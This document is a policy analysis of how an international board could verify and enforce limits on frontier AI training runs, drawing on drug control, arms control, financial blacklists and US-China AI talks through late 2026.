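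The Commission that receives INCB's referrals has also become divided. INCB reports that in 2024 the Commission adopted resolutions by vote for the first time, after decades of consensus, and that in 2025 members demanded votes on every draft. INCB names non-medical cannabis among the causes. If INCB reported a government to the Commission now, that government could expect several members to take its side.

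An AI board with the same power could recommend a halt to chip sales. This would raise less of a humanitarian objection, because hospitals could keep the chips they had. The threat would still be weak against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. American export controls already impose much of that penalty on China, whatever it does about an agreement, and the United States is home to the companies that design most of the chips.

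### Who may say that a state is in breach

A government that wants to avoid these steps can deny that the Board has the authority to judge it, as the State Department lawyer Virginia Patton Prugh did at the Commission's meeting in September 2022. CND Blog's unofficial notes, *CND thematic sessions on the implementation of all international drug policy commitments* (2022), record her argument that the parties are sovereign and agreed only to what the treaties say, and that the treaties authorise the Board only to administer and support. She added that her government fully supported the Board's work, and worried that some states wanted to narrow that work to passing judgement.

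Pavadia, the Board's president, told the same meeting that the treaties give the Board an oversight function. According to IDPC-GDPO, she also said that only the parties could determine the way forward on legalisation. The two women's positions were therefore closer than the dispute suggests, because Pavadia did not claim the final decision for the Board.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of judgement, a court's and a monitor's. A court's judgement settles what a treaty means and binds the parties. The 1961 convention gives that role to the International Court of Justice, and no state has taken the cannabis dispute there. A monitor forms an opinion because it needs one to do its job. The Board cannot use Article 14 against a state for "failure" to carry out the convention without first deciding that the state has failed. Prugh is right if she means that the Board cannot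 bind the United States to its reading of the treaty, but if she means that the Board may not form and publish a reading, the treaty's text contradicts her.

IDPC-GDPO also describe how a government could try to avoid action by arguing that its breach affects nobody abroad. The UN commentary says the Board need not act on a failure that has only domestic effects. IDPC-GDPO doubt that this passage covers legal cannabis, because it concerns badly run medical supply. An AI agreement should expressly rule out the argument, or a state could claim that an unapproved model was harmless to other countries as long as it stayed inside one company's building.

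### Two explanations of why states comply

Whether a board can restore compliance with only questions and publicity depends on why states break treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments mostly sign treaties that suit them and then keep them, partly because they feel bound and partly because reconsidering every obligation each time it applied would take too much effort. When governments fall short, it is usually because the wording is ambiguous, their administration is weak, or their economy or society needs time to change. In their view, penalties do little to fix these problems, and a treaty body does better to collect reports, settle disputes over meaning, help ministries that lack the capacity to comply, and keep asking governments to justify themselves. Scholars call this the managerial theory.

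George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that a high rate of compliance without penalties may only show that the negotiators asked for very little. They call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and states find shallow agreements easy to keep. According to this view, known as the enforcement theory, the deeper an agreement is, the more a state gains by cheating while others obey, and the larger the penalty has to be.

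Drug control has examples of both careless and deliberate breaches. Late and careless returns look like the failures that Chayes and Chayes describe, and the Board responds with letters and training courses. But Canada had a capable government that decided the law was worth the breach and admitted it was contravening the treaty. The treaties' wide membership does not show that they are deep, either. *(Re)framing Regime Performance* (2022) reports that 95 per cent of UN members have joined the 1961 convention, 93 per cent the 1971 convention and 97 per cent the 1988 convention, but argues that ratification is a poor measure of whether a system works.

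States sometimes obey costly rules if a breach is easy to see and immediately expensive. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compares two sets of rules against oil pollution by tankers. One limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and ships widely ignored it. The other required expensive equipment, such as separate ballast tanks, and nearly every tanker that needed it had it. Inspectors could see a missing tank in port, some states could detain the ship, and shipowners needed certificates to get insurance. The case supports the enforcement theory's view of penalties, but it also shows that drafters can make a breach visible through their choice of what to regulate.

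The depth of a frontier AI limit would depend mostly on its threshold. If states set the threshold above any run that a developer had planned, they could all comply without changing anything. A duty to give notice of large runs would also be fairly shallow, since European law already imposes one. The agreement becomes deep when somebody refuses to approve a run. The developer is then not allowed to use thousands of expensive chips as it wants, and its government wonders whether a rival is holding back.

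The AI board would still need managerial methods for much of its daily work. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether a failed experiment counts towards a run's total, or their estimates of the same run could differ by 30 per cent. But Chayes and Chayes themselves accept that states demand stricter compliance with treaties that touch national security. The drug control system survives dozens of missing returns, whereas one unapproved run by a leading developer could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement even if compliance were high on average.

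### What publicity does to governments

Human rights treaties are a useful test case because they work much as an AI board would. Their committees question governments about their reports and publish conclusions, but cannot impose penalties.

Early studies were discouraging. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly four decades and found that countries that had ratified a treaty often behaved no better than countries that had not, and sometimes behaved worse. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) examined public criticism of 145 countries by the UN, NGOs and the news media from 1975 to 2000. Some governments improved political rights after the criticism, but they rarely reduced killings or torture, and a few became more violent.

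Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful result in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019). They gathered data on states' reports to the UN Committee Against Torture and found that taking part in the reporting process was associated with less torture. They attribute this to the domestic response to a review, in which newspapers cover the hearing and legislators take up the recommendations. But governments that report conscientiously may already be trying to improve, and that is hard to separate from the effect of reporting.

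These studies rate countries on coarse scales, so their estimates cannot predict how much pressure an AI developer or its government would feel. Creamer and Simmons's explanation applies to AI better than the size of any effect in these studies. A finding against the United States would reach newspapers, courts and an opposition party that could use it, while China has no comparable domestic audience, so publishing a finding would put less pressure on China.

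Publicizing a breach can also lead others to punish the country responsible. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten, in *The Cost of Shame* (2009), found that countries condemned by the UN Commission on Human Rights later received substantially less in loans from the World Bank and other multilateral lenders. Aid from individual governments did not fall overall, perhaps because those governments had other reasons to support friendly countries.

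### Lists that move money

The Financial Action Task Force has made much more use of this indirect pressure. It cannot fine a state, but it assesses national rules against money laundering and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and can call on its members to take countermeasures against them, such as restricting financial dealings. Banks take notice of the lists because their regulators expect them to check customers from listed countries more closely, which costs money.

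Several studies have tried to measure the effect of listing:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold (2021), for the International Monetary Fund | 89 emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017, with machine learning to select the control variables | Capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average after grey-listing |
| Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) | Records of payments between countries over the SWIFT bank-messaging network | Listed countries received up to 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments; the number they sent did not change |
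| Kudrle (2009) | Financial flows before and after earlier blacklists of tax havens | No large or consistent effect |

The International Monetary Fund's figure is very large, and the other two results suggest treating it with some caution. Grey-listed countries have weak financial rules to begin with, and investors may have been leaving for other reasons. But governments behave as if the lists matter. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime. Turkey joined the grey list in October 2021 and left it in June 2024, after reforms.

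The lists have worked much less well on governments that were already isolated or too important to isolate. North Korea and Iran spent years on the black list without satisfying the Task Force. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the owners of companies, but the Task Force never put the country on the grey list. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members did not agree to blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

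A list published by an AI board would need an audience that, like the banks, had something to lose by ignoring it. The most likely candidates are chip suppliers, cloud companies and insurers. They could put real pressure on a medium-sized country hosting an unapproved data centre. Nvidia and TSMC seem much less likely to stop supplying the United States because the board had listed it.

### When cheating pays

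In *After Detection – What?* (1961), Fred Iklé, an American strategist, warned that arms-control negotiators were concentrating on how to catch a violator and neglecting what to do next. A government that expects to get away with a breach after its discovery has little reason to fear inspectors. Cheating pays when

G > p × L,

where G is what the state gains by cheating, p is the chance that others detect the breach in time to respond, and L is the loss that then follows. L includes any part of the gain that the response takes away. The formula gives the chance of timely detection that would be needed to make cheating unprofitable:

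| Loss compared with the gain | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| Half as large | No chance is high enough |
| Twice as large | Above 50 per cent |
| Five times as large | Above 20 per cent |
| Twenty times as large | Above 5 per cent |

If the loss is smaller than the gain, even perfect monitoring will not deter a government that thinks only in these terms. A board that can impose little loss itself depends on what other states do with its findings, and they may do nothing. Suppose that a secret run is worth 10 to a state, in any unit. The chance of timely detection is 70 per cent, the chance that others then respond is 30 per cent, and their response would cost the state 30. The expected loss is

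0.7 × 0.3 × 30 = 6.3,

so cheating pays. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 9, and cheating would still pay. If detection stayed at 70 per cent but the chance of a response doubled to 60 per cent, the expected loss would be 12.6 and cheating would no longer pay. In this example the money would be better spent on agreeing a response in advance than on another satellite.

False accusations weaken deterrence as well, because a state that expects punishment either way has less reason to obey. Deterrence depends on how much more risk a cheat faces than an honest state. In the earlier example of mismatched drug returns, that difference was 60 percentage points before the Board wrote to governments and 54 points afterwards. Asking for explanations before publishing would therefore reduce deterrence very little and spare nine tenths of the honest states that would otherwise be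 accused, although it takes time.

The condition leaves out some things that favour compliance. A government may care about keeping its word, and it would have to persuade its own engineers and lawyers to break a national law. The condition also leaves out the fear that a rival is already cheating, which would make a government value a secret training run of its own more. If that government also thinks the first country with a much better model will dominate the others, no realistic loss may be enough to deter it. A credible report that the rival is complying would reduce that fear, and an AI board could provide one without any power to punish.

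Between the United States and China, the most believable penalty for a breach is that the other side stops complying too. Neither needs a board's permission to do so. But this would end the agreement, so the injured state may hesitate. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a new cruise missile. Russia denied it. By the time the United States left the treaty in August 2019, Russia had deployed the missile, according to NATO.

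### Finding out in time

A board that followed INCB's calendar would struggle to meet the "timely" part of the deterrence condition. Suppose a developer starts an unapproved run on 1 February 2027 and finishes it 100 days later, in mid-May. Under the drug rules, the government's annual figures for 2027 would be due on 30 June 2028. INCB accepted data for its 2024 report until 1 November of that year and published the report the following March. On the same schedule, the finding would appear in March 2029, almost 22 months after the run ended.

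A rival that had kept its chips and methods ready could then start a 100-day run and finish in June 2029. The cheat would have had the better model to itself for about 25 months. If the board had published its finding at the end of June 2027, that lead would have been about five months. Faster detection cannot undo the training, but it greatly reduces what the cheat gains.

Nuclear inspectors work backwards from this problem. The IAEA's traditional goals for detecting a diversion depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. They allow about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. An AI board could set its deadlines by the number of chips at stake. At 16-bit speeds and 40 per cent utilisation, the time needed to reach 10^26 operations is:

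| Chips used | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | About a year |
| 20,000 | About 145 days |
| 100,000 | About 29 days |

The clusters that are easiest to hide are therefore also the slowest, which helps the board somewhat. But an annual return due the following June would arrive too late even for the slowest. Quarterly returns, which the drug treaty already requires for trade, would be clearly better. A secret run can't start until chips have arrived and a building has gone up, so a gap in the trade figures could give several months' warning. An unapproved run on declared chips might give no such warning.

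The board would then have to reach a conclusion. Article 14 sets no deadline for any of its steps, and a government can delay for months by giving partial answers or none. Some governments don't answer when the Board asks about trade discrepancies. The treaty does set deadlines for when the Board wants to cut a country's opium estimate. The government has one month to explain, and the cut takes effect 90 days after notice of the decision. Even those deadlines add up to four months, longer than the run in the example.

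Slow findings have sometimes done little harm. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the breach until 1989, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The delay mattered little because the radar was not yet working. Delay might also matter little if an AI board found a half-built data centre. But if the model were already finished, the state could delete its declared copy in front of witnesses and nobody could be sure that it had not kept another.

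## What further powers would add, and whether states would grant them

States once wrote a stronger drug treaty than the one they have now. A 1953 protocol allowed only seven named countries to export opium, limited the stocks they could hold, and let the Permanent Central Opium Board impose a binding embargo on a country that broke the rules. The protocol needed ratification by at least three of the seven to take effect, and too few had ratified it by January 1961, when delegates from 73 states met in New York to negotiate the Single Convention. The protocol took effect in March 1963 and the Single Convention began to replace it in December 1964, so the Board's power to impose a binding embargo was in force for about 21 months.

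### The bargain of 1961

According to Boister, the delegates in New York wanted incompatible things. India, Turkey and other countries that grew opium, coca or cannabis wanted weak controls on their crops. Britain, Switzerland, West Germany and other manufacturers opposed limits on their medicines. They also opposed extending the 1953 controls on farming, because they feared this would reduce support for the new treaty. The Soviet bloc objected to any powerful supervisory body. The United States, France, Sweden and Brazil were among the countries that wanted strict control.

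The strict group lost the binding embargo and the local inquiries. Earlier drafts went further: they would have let an international body revise a government's estimate without that government's consent, and required a clearing house to approve every export. States rejected the revisions as an intrusion on their sovereignty. They rejected the clearing house mainly because it would have delayed supplies. The United States disliked the final treaty enough to campaign for the 1953 protocol instead. In 1962 it cast the only vote in the Economic and Social Council against a resolution supporting the final treaty.

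About 95 per cent of UN members have since joined the weaker treaty, but the evidence that its weakness brought them in is mixed. The 1953 protocol had other features that put states off, above all the closed list, which shut out any country that hoped to start exporting. In 1972 states strengthened the Board somewhat, and nearly all the parties accepted the change. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors far more power than the Board has, and 193 states belong to it.

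Limiting enforcement powers probably mattered most for getting a few countries to join. An opium treaty would have been nearly useless without the main producers, and most of them would not accept one that let outsiders stop their exports. An AI agreement similarly depends on the United States and China, so its drafters should focus more on what those two will accept than on how many states join.

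### Seven additions to a reporting board

The table lists powers that states could add to an AI board, roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Addition | Premise it helps | National law it needs | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information and whistleblowers | Fourth: undeclared activity | Protection for people who write to the board directly | Accusations based on rumour or foreign intelligence |
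| Binding ceilings on chip exports | Fifth: consequences | Export licences that officials must refuse above the ceiling | Exporting states lose control of the trade |
| Accredited auditors | Second: checks on reports | A duty to admit auditors and let them report abroad | Trade secrets |
| Jurisdictional certification | First and fifth: laws applied, consequences | Bans on trade with uncertified countries | The cost of cutting off a large market |
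| Visits on request | Second: checks on reports | Permission for foreign inspectors to enter private buildings | Mild, because the state can refuse |
| Challenge inspections | Fourth: undeclared activity | Entry without the owner's consent | Sovereignty and military secrets |
| Permanent inspectors and hardware checks | Second: runs on a developer's own chips | A duty to accept foreign staff and equipment | Espionage |

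None of these fixes the third premise, because counting operations more accurately would not make compute a better guide to danger.

### Information, ceilings and auditors

States would give up least by letting the board make wider use of outside information. Besides letting it read satellite images and company records, the parties could promise not to obstruct satellites or hide data centres from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interfering with this kind of surveillance, and seven bans on concealment, in arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. All of them were in bilateral treaties, so including one in a multilateral agreement would be new.

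Whistleblowers need stronger protection under national law. California protects developers' employees who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority, but its law does not mention international bodies. An engineer on a classified project could go to prison for writing to one. Governments might extend the civilian protection to cover reports to an international body, but few would let their own defence staff report to foreigners.

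Export ceilings would copy the part of the drug system that comes closest to a binding power. Each country would have a yearly limit on imports of AI chips, and exporting states would have to refuse sales above it. Suppose a country may import 20,000 chips a year, and the board finds that 8,000 of its earlier imports are not in any declared data centre. A single deduction, like the Board's, would cut the next year's limit to 12,000, but the hidden chips would keep working and could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a year. If the deduction were repeated every year until the chips were accounted for, the country would lose 24,000 legal imports over three years by keeping 8,000 chips hidden.

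That would be a real penalty for a country that buys its chips abroad. It is less clear how anyone would set the ceiling. Drug estimates start from what patients need, but there is no similar measure of how many AI chips a country needs. The ceiling would also do little to constrain a country that made its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it may buy under licence because it is building its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind.

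The United States already limits chip sales to China without an international body. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened those limits again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. An agreed ceiling would also bind other exporters, which Washington might welcome, but it would stop an American president from relaxing the limits as part of a trade deal. China would be permanently accepting a restriction it now opposes.

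Accredited auditors would address the biggest gap in the paper records, runs on a developer's own chips in its own country. The AI board would approve the auditing firms. National law would require developers to admit the auditors, forbid developers to dismiss them, and allow the auditors to send their findings abroad. The six companies in the White House accord are already hiring outside auditors, though the companies choose the terms. Private checks can still fail. Governments have long relied on private societies to survey ships, and the tanker Erika had valid certificates when it broke up off Brittany in December 1999.

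A dispute over company accounts suggests that China could accept this kind of scrutiny if the penalty for refusing were large enough. For more than a decade Beijing kept American regulators from inspecting the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York, citing secrecy and sovereignty. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually have stopped trading in those companies' shares. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the American regulator reported full access. However, the audit files those inspectors reviewed in Hong Kong are much less sensitive than the training logs of a leading AI model.

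### Certifying countries

Jurisdictional certification would add pressure without sending inspectors to every developer. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to write the agreed rules into law and have a regulator able to enforce them. The regulator matters because, in the earlier example, North and South had the same law but only North applied it.

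Trager and colleagues sketch three licences that each country might have to require:

- Developers would need one for any model above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 operations, and would have to describe the training method, data and hardware in advance.
- Firms that train large models would need one for themselves, which would depend on their security and their record of compliance.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too. They would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

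Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade, by refusing imports of products whose supply chains include AI from them and possibly also by refusing to sell them chips. In the strongest version, a country must write these bans into its own law to be certified. Punishment would then be the default unless governments were persuaded to stop it, so nobody would have to persuade them to punish an offender when each would prefer that another bear the cost.

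Some evidence suggests that penalties like this work. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most kinds of treaty had failed to produce their intended effects, while trade and finance treaties generally succeeded. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to help the kinds that had failed. Aviation offers a closer precedent. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its safety rating in September 2023.

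Mexico could not easily do without the American market. The scheme would be much harder to use against the United States, because other countries would have to give up American models and stop selling the country chips from Taiwan. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left, others might follow and the strong version could collapse. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because software crosses borders more easily than aircraft, and customs officers cannot tell which AI model was used to design an imported product such as a washing machine.

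The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues argue that military controls would take longer to negotiate and that civilian rules could serve as a trial for them. That is a sensible way to start, but a certified country could still carry out a forbidden run in a defence ministry's data centre. Certification would therefore give considerable support to the first and fifth premises but very little to the fourth.

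### Visits and challenge inspections

An AI board could ask to visit a declared data centre and count its chips, but the state could refuse. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals might welcome the visit. Hans Blix, who directed the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, compared his inspectors to those of a lift company, because a notice saying that the owner had inspected the lift would be less convincing. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a small country could also ask the international body to monitor its firms, which would save it the cost of building a technical agency.

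How much a refusal reveals depends on why honest states refuse. Suppose that 10 per cent of states are cheating, that cheats refuse 60 per cent of requests, and that honest states refuse 10 per cent. The chance that a state which refuses is cheating is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 40 per cent.

If honest states refused half of all requests to protect their companies' secrets, the chance that a refusing state was breaking the agreement would be only about 12 per cent. Strong confidentiality rules would give honest states less reason to refuse, so refusals would be less common and more suspicious.

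A state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the organisation's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No member is publicly known to have demanded one since the treaty took effect in 1997. The United States has accused Russia of keeping a chemical weapons programme but has not demanded a challenge inspection there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections have historically gone unused when a great power backs the suspected state. An accuser also risks looking foolish if inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal the source of its suspicion.

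Governments have been more willing to request inspections when inspections were routine. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to accept up to three inspections a year of their military activities, with no right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and other inspections soon followed. The yearly quota made a request look less like an accusation. An AI agreement could copy this by giving each party a few inspections that it is expected to use.

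Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest another way around the problem, in which unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. Such activity might show up in power-grid data, chip exports or patterns of cloud use. No government would have to accuse another, and the parties would agree on what counted as unusual before they knew which state it would implicate. But governments and companies would supply most of these data, so a state that intended to cheat would try to make its own data look normal.

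National law can also greatly weaken challenge inspections. The American statute implementing the chemical weapons treaty lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and requires a warrant when a site's owner does not consent. Congress would probably want at least as much protection for the country's leading AI laboratories. If the United States kept such a veto, China would have little reason to give up its own.

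### Inspectors who stay

Permanent inspectors and devices attached to the chips could check whether a declared data centre was doing the work it declared, which no visit or annual audit can do reliably. These measures would also require the most from governments. Developers would have to let in foreign staff and connect equipment they had not built, and each side would suspect the other of using the inspections to learn its methods. According to Trager and colleagues, some states are already believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets.

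It might help if the United States and China inspected each other. In Andersson Sundén and colleagues' data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, and multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. Argentina and Brazil combined the two approaches in 1991. Through a joint agency, each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear sites, while the IAEA carries out its own checks and draws its own conclusions. An AI board could similarly monitor most countries itself and receive the findings of a separate arrangement between the United States and China.

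Staffing an inspectorate would be awkward but affordable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Paying a hundred inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of the price of a $20 billion data centre. The UN's pay scales would rule out such salaries, so states might need to create the inspectorate outside the UN system.

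### Where to start

Supporters of a light body would create the reporting system first and add powers later. A board that collected reports would force governments to agree on what counts as a training run, set up national offices and build the chip records that inspectors would eventually need. The IAEA developed roughly like this, gaining much wider access in 1997 after its failure in Iraq. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

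The weakness of this case is that the IAEA took 40 years to gain that wider access. Powers can also shrink, as they did between 1953 and 1961.

MIRI's researchers would want more than reports from the start. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, and they make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Under a halt like theirs, a party that complies gives up a great deal while one that cheats gains a lead, so an unfounded report of compliance could be worse than no report. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want a purpose-built inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use on-site inspections as a backup.

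They are right about an agreement that bars states from something they badly want to do. Having to give notice of large training runs is much less demanding, and states would lose little by starting with a weak board to oversee that requirement. The danger is that governments would keep the weak board when they adopted stricter limits.

President Trump rejects the limits themselves, so better verification would not answer his objection. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and should not work with China on AI, because the country was far ahead, according to the Al Jazeera report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

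Other critics object to China as a partner. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports their view that Beijing has a long record of deception in arms control and would use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. It concedes that this may be true, and adds that the 2024 Geneva talks made no meaningful progress. One reply to these critics would be better verification, which a state needs more when it distrusts the other side. But they would be among the first to object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

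### Where governments stood in early December 2026

The clearest official support for a new institution is the leaders' call that Finland's president published on 21 September. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so its 22 signatures represented 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined, since the list was open to new signatures, or the count may have included Finland twice. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list.

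The text does not mention inspecting or penalising states. But it asks companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks, a role fairly close to that of the accredited auditors described above. The signatories have some leverage, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. They could set up a reporting board among themselves, but it would cover few of the largest training runs.

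Britain may try to bring in more countries. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach the governments that the leaders' call did not.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one, as Xiao recounts. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another dialogue in November.

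Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel carries only what a government chooses to send, so it provides less information than the drug treaty's compulsory returns.

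Accounts of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. If the leaders agreed on guardrails, they have apparently not published them, and neither government seems to have announced results from the dialogue due that month.

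The one definite promise Bessent described, according to AsiaOne, was the leaders' agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has published a way to check this, and counting chips would not help, because the same computer can either advise an officer or act without one. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

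Researchers from the two sides have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn broad aims for AI into specific claims that the other side could check. It discusses methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, these vary in maturity and need more research and testing. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

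A joint Cold War experiment offers a model for that work. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site to find out whether their instruments could verify a limit on the size of tests. The two governments had signed a treaty setting that limit in 1974 but brought it into force only in 1990, after agreeing on how to check it. The United States and China could run a similar trial at one data centre in each country without first agreeing to a treaty or a new institution.
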